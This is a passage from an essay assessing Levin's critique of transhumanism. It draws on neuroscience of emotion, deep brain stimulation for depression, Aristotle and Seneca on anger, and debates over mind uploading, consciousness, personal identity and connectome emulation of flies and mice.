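Recordings from single cells avoid that problem, but researchers can make them on a large scale only in animals. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Twelve laboratories gave the mice the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct response and heard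 a burst of noise after a wrong one. When the patch was too faint to see, the mouse could still do better than chance by remembering which side it had appeared on more often lately.

Meshulam and colleagues could tell from activity in nearly every brain region whether the mouse had just been rewarded, and could work out the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions they analysed. Signals about the coming choice were also widespread, including in parts of the hindbrain that earlier research on such decisions had mostly ignored. The researchers conclude that the brain does not rely on just a few specialised systems for a task like this.

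Only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to the side on which the visual patch was shown, compared with 4 per cent that responded to the choice. The visual signal appeared first in the regions that textbooks assign to sight and reached others later. The mouse brain therefore has both specialised areas and widely shared signals, and Levin's emphasis on networks captures only part of this.

The study also examined decisions and did not measure anger or grief. The researchers point out that even the reward signal may mostly reflect the movements of licking up the water. A region can also carry a signal without being needed for the behaviour. Earlier experimenters sometimes silenced regions that seemed to be involved in a decision and found that the animal performed about as well as before. Someone planning an intervention needs to know the effect of changing a region, which recordings can't show.

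In humans, the best evidence for specialised regions comes from such interventions. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) passed a current through part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, in a man who had electrodes there because of his epilepsy. The face of the person in front of him seemed to turn into someone else's, while other objects hardly changed. So at least some mental functions have a particular location. Levin needs the narrower claim that emotions, unlike face recognition, do not, and Wager's results support it.

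### Whether appraisal theory has won

Levin says that appraisal theory has "superseded" its rivals, and that transhumanists are on the losing side of a dispute that lasted decades. But Scherer, himself an appraisal theorist, argues in a 2022 article that the main theories of emotion differ less than people think, and he doesn't claim that appraisal theory has won. He calls the usual short summaries of the theories "caricatures". Paul Ekman, the best-known basic-emotion theorist, accepts that people appraise events, sometimes automatically and sometimes at length. According to Scherer, the theorists mostly disagree about which part of an emotional episode deserves the most attention.

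Basic-emotion theory also has many adherents. In a survey of 149 emotion researchers that Ekman published in 2016, 91 per cent counted anger as an empirically established emotion and 90 per cent counted fear. Ekman had an interest in the outcome, but the figures would hardly be so high if specialists had abandoned the theory. Its defenders have also kept working on it. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2017) showed people more than two thousand short videos and sorted their reported feelings into 27 kinds of emotion, many of which shaded into one another. They argue that these kinds describe experience better than a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. Their findings support the existence of distinct emotions but provide little evidence about whether those emotions have dedicated brain machinery.

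Levin's summary also leaves out a third rival, Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructionist theory, which holds that the brain builds each emotion on the spot as its best guess about what a situation means. *A Systems View of Emotion in Socio-political Context* counts it among the most prominent constructionist theories. Dual-process theory is also still in use, sometimes alongside Scherer's. *Toward a Theory of Emotions in Competitive Sports* extends his model by separating quick, automatic appraisals from later planning, and notes that the result agrees with dual-process theory.

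"Superseded" is therefore too strong, but Levin's case against transhumanists doesn't depend on the word. It needs only the claim that emotion and evaluation are hard to separate, and most of the rival theorists accept some version of that. Barrett's theory may even support her case better than Scherer's does. If the brain assembles anger afresh each time, there may be no single thing for a technician to remove. Some appraisal theorists hold a similar view. *The CODA Model* describes a branch of appraisal theory in which each appraisal contributes separately to the response, and no pattern of appraisals amounts to anger.

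### Changing a mood with an electrode

The fact that cognition and emotion depend on each other doesn't rule out changing an emotion on purpose. A mechanic can adjust a car engine's idle speed even though the engine's parts depend on one another. Deep brain stimulation, an electrode treatment surgeons already use for Parkinson's disease, directly tests whether moods can be adjusted in the same way.

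Bejjani and colleagues (1999) tested electrodes in a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Seconds after they switched on one contact, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted less than two minutes after they switched it off. The other contacts, a few millimetres away, did not have this effect. A small current in one place profoundly changed her mood, however widely the brain distributes its signals.

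Attempts to relieve depression with brain stimulation have had less consistent results. Helen Mayberg and colleagues (2005) stimulated an area deep in the frontal lobes of six people with severe depression that no other treatment had helped, and four were still much better after six months. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) had disappointing results in a controlled trial with ninety patients. All ninety had the implant, but the researchers switched it on in only sixty of them at first. After six months, 20 per cent of those sixty had responded, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. About half of the patients had improved after two years, but by then all of them were receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

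Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues (2023) reported that nine of ten patients responded within six months, again without a comparison group. Their surgeons used scans of each patient's brain to aim at a point where several bundles of nerve fibres meet. If this targeting explains the better result, knowing about networks helped them to hit the target. Levin treats hubs as a reason to expect failure, but a small intervention at a hub can also have a large effect.

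The integration of emotion and cognition can even work in the transhumanists' favour. Severe depression makes it hard to concentrate and remember, so relieving it often improves a person's thinking. This improvement would be surprising if mood and cognition were separate.

Integration therefore makes side effects likely but doesn't rule out targeted change. The electrodes have not removed an emotion, however. Doctors who treat depression hope that a patient will recover her ordinary range of feeling, including sadness when something sad happens. If surgery left her unable to grieve for her mother, they would regard that as a complication. As with stimulants, the gains bring people back towards normal functioning. No result so far suggests that a healthy person would think better if she were unable to grieve.

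### Aristotle on being angry at the right things

Levin turns to Aristotle on whether anger is worth keeping, which the points above don't settle. Aristotle emphasised reason, but he thought that living well requires reason and emotion to work together. Martinelli quotes Levin as saying that his concern is "attaining balance" among our capabilities, including "harmony of aims". For Aristotle, merely holding anger down with reason is self-control, which he ranks below the virtue of a person whose anger already agrees with her judgement.

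Levin says that psychologists rightly see Aristotle as a forerunner of appraisal theory. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines anger as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, for an apparent and undeserved slight. In *On the Soul*, he adds that a student of nature would describe it as a boiling of the blood around the heart. His account thus includes an evaluation, a feeling, an urge to act and a bodily change, all of which appear in Scherer's model. Scherer told Scarantino that Aristotle was one of the first to take this approach, in opposition to Plato, who gave emotion its own compartment in the soul.

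Aristotle contributes a standard for judging emotions, which neuroscience lacks. He praises the person who is angry at the right things and with the right people, in the right way and for the right length of time. By that standard, Nadia's anger at Tom is a correct response to what he did, and someone who felt nothing would miss part of the situation. The resemblance between Aristotle's view and modern neuroscience is not further evidence about the brain, because he thought the brain cooled the blood and so can't have anticipated the science in any detail.

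Levin still has to defend the standard, because others have accepted the same psychology and drawn the opposite conclusion. The Stoics also thought that anger contains a judgement. Seneca argued in *On Anger* that an angry person has accepted that someone has wronged her and that she ought to take revenge. He considered the thought about revenge mistaken and concluded that we should reason ourselves out of anger altogether. A transhumanist could share Seneca's goal and propose a faster method. To answer that proposal, Levin would have to show that some anger is justified, which brain scans cannot establish.

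Levin's best material is Aristotle's remarks about people with too little anger. He says those who are not angry when they should be seem foolish, and that it is slavish to put up with insults to oneself or one's friends. He also thinks many people get angry too often or stay angry too long. A drug that calmed a violent man might bring him closer to Aristotle's ideal, as long as he could still get angry when someone hurt his children.

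## Mind uploading and the view of the mind as information

Some transhumanists want to leave the brain behind and continue as programs running on a computer, which they call mind uploading. In *Slate*, Levin wrote that they assume the patterns of information that make us up could be translated into digital form. She considers this part of the informational view, the belief that what is real and knowable, including minds and genes, consists of units of information. She told the American Philosophical Association that transhumanists' confidence that radical enhancement is feasible ultimately rests on this view.

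### From codebreaking to the genetic code

Levin told Ebbets that the informational view dates from the Second World War and its aftermath, when scientists applied concepts from codebreaking and computing to living things. According to Martinelli, the works Levin discusses include a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who treated a neuron as a switch that fires if enough of its inputs are active. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs are active computes "and", while one that fires when either is active computes "or". Some inputs block firing, which makes "not" possible, so a network of such neurons can evaluate any formula of basic logic.

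Norbert Wiener described both animals and machines in terms of signals and feedback. Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, quote his remark that "information is information, not matter or energy". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener suggested that only technical difficulties stop us from sending a person by telegraph, an idea close to mind uploading.

According to The Hedgehog Review's *The Human and the Digital* (2018), John von Neumann, for whom the standard computer design is named, was in the audience when McCulloch spoke at the first Hixon Symposium. Von Neumann's own lecture there compared brains with computing machines. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that the order of the bases in DNA is a code that carries genetic information.

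Levin argues that people came to take these comparisons literally. Aaron Landry, reviewing her book in *Philosophy in Review*, says she faults transhumanists for thinking of the brain as a machine, when they should at most think of it as like one. Singh likewise reports her saying that they confuse metaphors with reality. Her criticism doesn't fit von Neumann well, because he warned in his lecture that treating neurons as simple switches was an idealisation, and that the body mixes all-or-nothing signals with continuous chemical ones.

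A comparison with a machine can turn out to be literally true. People built pumps long before anyone understood that the heart pumps blood. The wartime origin of the informational view therefore doesn't count against it unless brains and genes work differently from how the metaphors suggest.

Genes contain a real code for proteins, in which each group of three bases either specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. Levin objects to the further idea that genes "code for" traits such as intelligence and kindness. She favours developmental systems theory, which holds that neither genes nor any other influence on an organism has "ultimate causal control", in the words of the philosopher Susan Oyama, quoted at BioEdge.

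### Cognition as the handling of information

Levin says transhumanists define cognition as acquiring, processing and using information. On this definition, a better mind takes in more, works faster and forgets less. Her examples in *Slate* include Bostrom's posthuman, who could read and remember every book in the Library of Congress, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that posthumans will absorb the entire web.

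Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of information helps to explain Levin's unease. A message that is one of eight equally likely possibilities carries three bits of information, whatever it means, so someone could take in an enormous number of bits without any sense of which ones matter. Bostrom, however, wants his posthuman to understand the books as well as remember them.

Levin objects that cognition, understood as acquiring, processing and using information, lacks the insight needed for discovery. Recent mathematical results have made this objection harder to sustain. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026). The model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In "A digestion of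 the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), Terence Tao thought brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Both models work by processing information in this way, so either such processing can amount to insight or mathematical discovery doesn't require insight. Neither possibility settles whether the models are conscious or whether uploading would work.

In the BioEdge extracts, Levin connects the informational definition to the compartments she criticises elsewhere. She thinks transhumanists expect to improve cognition on its own because they regard it as handling units of information. The two ideas are separable, though. In a spreadsheet where every cell refers to the others, everything is information, yet nobody can alter one cell without changing the rest. Evidence that brain functions spread across networks counts against compartments, but neuroscientists who study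 those networks often describe them as carrying information.

### Copying a brain

The usual proposal for uploading is whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. Chalmers (2014) describes several methods in *Mind Uploading*. The one that many people expect to become feasible first destroys the brain. Technicians freeze or otherwise preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, for instance with an electron microscope.

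Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. The result is a wiring diagram. To run it as a simulation, the technicians must add equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. In the simplest models, an incoming signal raises or lowers the neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. This voltage leaks away between signals, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

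Finally, a computer runs the model by calculating, in tiny time steps, which neurons fire and how their firing affects the others. The emulation also needs something to perceive and some way to act, so the technicians connect it to a robot or to a simulated body in a simulated world.

Chalmers also describes a gradual method, in which tiny devices learn to imitate Dave's neurons one at a time and then replace them. A third method would leave Dave unharmed, but it would require a scanner that could record individual synapses in a living brain.

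### What Levin says about uploading

Levin gives uploading one footnote in her 2024 paper on the "less visible side" of transhumanism. She notes that some transhumanists, such as Max More, hope for immortality through uploading, and she refers readers to Patrick Hopkins and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner for doubts about it. Her chapter-by-chapter summary of her book for the American Philosophical Association doesn't mention uploading, and the book's table of contents lists no section on it in the sixth chapter, which covers the informational view. Singh mentions it only as one of the methods that More and Anders Sandberg recommend.

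The New Atlantis (2010), reporting on a talk by Hopkins, notes that he is himself a transhumanist. In the talk, he examined the metaphors people use for uploading. They say that the mind is "in" the brain and that we could "move" it to a computer, as if it were water poured from one jug into another. John Danaher, writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises Hopkins's complaint as bad metaphors combined with bad metaphysics. In his 2012 paper, Hopkins allows that the technology might work, but argues that a scanner only produces a description of a person's brain. Someone then builds a second thing from that description, and nothing travels from the first to the second. He thinks that transhumanists, who mostly reject souls, have begun treating the mind as if it were a soul.

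Sorgner, also sympathetic to transhumanism, called his 2021 chapter "Transhumanism Without Mind Uploading and Immortality". In *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, published the same year, he argues that every conscious being we know of is alive and carbon-based, so we have little reason to expect a digital being to be conscious. He also thinks that literal immortality is unattainable, and that transhumanists should aim for longer healthy lives instead.

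Anything more than this is an inference from Levin's views. Her view that the mind has no separate compartments does not imply that uploading must fail, because an emulation copies the whole brain without sorting it into faculties. If Dave's anger, memory and reasoning depend on one another, a complete copy would preserve that dependence. Levin's view even suggests that copying the whole brain is the right way to copy someone's reasoning, since it would be a mistake to copy the reasoning alone.

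Levin's objections would apply again if somebody tried to improve the copy. A faithful emulation of Dave would be as forgetful and bad-tempered as he was, and a programmer who wanted to delete his temper would risk damaging his judgement. The programmer could undo a mistake, which a surgeon usually can't, but would be experimenting on a person if the emulation were conscious.

Rejecting the view that reality is information does not by itself rule out uploading, although Burdett and Leung think that uploading presupposes this view. Someone could believe in uploading without thinking that rocks or rivers consist of information. She would only need to think that reproducing the brain's organisation is enough to produce a mind and, if she hopes to survive the procedure, enough to produce the same person. Burdett and Leung also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who believes that reality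 is ultimately informational and that a person is a "packet of information", yet dismisses transhumanist claims as fanciful.

### Whether the upload would be conscious

Chalmers argues that organisation is enough for consciousness. Suppose that surgeons replace Dave's neurons one at a time, until none are left, with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Dave therefore behaves as he always has and still says that he is conscious. If he is no longer conscious, his consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way.

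If Dave's consciousness ended suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, he would at some stage see only grey, say, while sincerely describing bright colours and reasoning as well as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that Dave would remain conscious throughout. Consciousness would then be more like computing, which a simulated computer really does, than like wetness, which a simulated rainstorm lacks.

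Dave's reports are weaker evidence than they appear, because the devices reproduce everything that leads to his speech. He would say the same things even if his experience had faded. Chalmers therefore has to rely on how odd it would be for a rational person to be so wrong about his own experience. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see, show that such errors are possible, although they often have other cognitive problems and Dave has none.

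A better reply is to doubt that the silicon devices could exist. The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that neurons do far more than pass on pulses. They change shape, for example, and some release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through nearby cells. A device that did all of this might have to be so much like a neuron that nobody would call it silicon. Chalmers explicitly assumes that exact functional duplicates are possible. He could reply that only some of what neurons do matters to the mind, which is plausible, but someone would then have to find out which functions those are.

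Massimo Pigliucci's contribution to the same volume, also called *Mind uploading* (2014), compares consciousness with photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without making sugar. The comparison illustrates the biological view but does not support it, because the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like making sugar or doing a sum.

Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch raised a more specific objection in 2015, arguing that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. A network of devices wired like Dave's neurons might therefore be conscious, but an ordinary computer simulating that network would not be. Their theory is controversial, but it shows that Chalmers's argument about replacement parts doesn't automatically extend to software.

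Bess, in *Appendix K*, argues that human consciousness requires a human body and a life among other people, so a machine would have to reproduce the body as well as the brain. Levin doesn't make this objection, but it is probably the one that best fits her other views. Scherer's theory, which she favours, counts bodily changes as part of an emotion, so an upload with no pulse or hormones might not feel anger as Dave did. Aristotle's views also partly fit the objection. Hilary Putnam, who did much to develop the view that minds depend on organisation, credited him with seeing that form is what matters, but Aristotle also remarked that nobody could make a saw out of wool, which suggests that the material matters too.

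Chalmers allows the upload to have an artificial body, and technicians could simulate Dave's hormones as well as his neurons. The objection from embodiment therefore means that uploading would be a much bigger job, but it doesn't show that uploading is impossible unless consciousness needs living tissue, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Whether it would be Dave

Even if a conscious program replaced Dave, he could still be dead. Suppose the scanner left him unharmed and he went home. Few people would think that the program was Dave. Chalmers asks why it should count as Dave if the scanner destroys him instead.

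He also gives an opposing argument. If surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month, he seems to survive every operation, and after a hundred months none of the original brain remains. It is hard to see why doing the same thing in an hour, or all at once, should kill him.

People who think we survive uploading can say that when the scanner leaves Dave unharmed, he survives both in his original body and as the upload. They compare this to surgeons separating the halves of his brain and putting each in a new body. People who think uploading kills us can say that gradual replacement preserves Dave only because he survives from each stage to the next, whereas a scan has no intermediate stages. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident of survival only when the upload is gradual.

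The philosopher Susan Schneider, a former enthusiast, is much less hopeful. At a festival debate that Edwards describes in *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature*, she said that you would "kill yourself and produce a copy". In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, compared with 27 per cent for survival.

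Pessimists about scanning share Levin's doubt that it can make people immortal, and they have the better case. Whether a program made by scanning Dave's brain is Dave should depend on how it relates to him, and it would be strange if killing him in the next room could change the answer.

These doubts matter less to someone who wants to create posthumans and doesn't mind dying first, because a conscious copy could still be the start of a new kind of being. They also don't apply to other forms of enhancement. A reply to the critic Mark Gubrud at IEET says that the movement's leading figures would all agree that transhumanism can succeed without uploading.

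### What scientists can copy so far

The fruit fly is the best test of the procedure. In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring map of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025, Stuart Berg and colleagues released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which have 166,691 neurons in total. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the female fly's.

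Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's wiring into a working model in 2024, using simple equations like those described above. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected the model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The model didn't include the nerve cord, which controls a fly's legs, so separate software turned the activity of a few neurons into steps.

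Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same basic electrical properties and estimated the strength of each connection by counting synapses. They left out learning, direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the chemicals that alter a fly's mood-like states, such as hunger. The model behaves like a fly in some ways, but there is little reason to think it retains anything this particular fly had learned. Someone who hoped to wake up as an upload would want these omitted details preserved.

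Mouse research is further from emulation. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. This volume is about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain and contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare the cells' activity with their connections.

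Later that year, a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds. The team built the model from data on many mice, so it represents a typical cortex rather than any one animal's. The simulation shows that computers can handle a model of this size, but finding out what the model should contain is a separate problem.

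In a related complaint about transhumanists in general, Levin told the American Philosophical Association that they write as though posthumanity required no fundamental scientific discoveries. She quoted the posthuman in Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", who tells humanity that it has all the materials and must become "master builders". Research on the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, supports her complaint. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons in 1986. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the neurons one at a time and found that signals often did not spread as expected from the map, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that travel outside the mapped connections.
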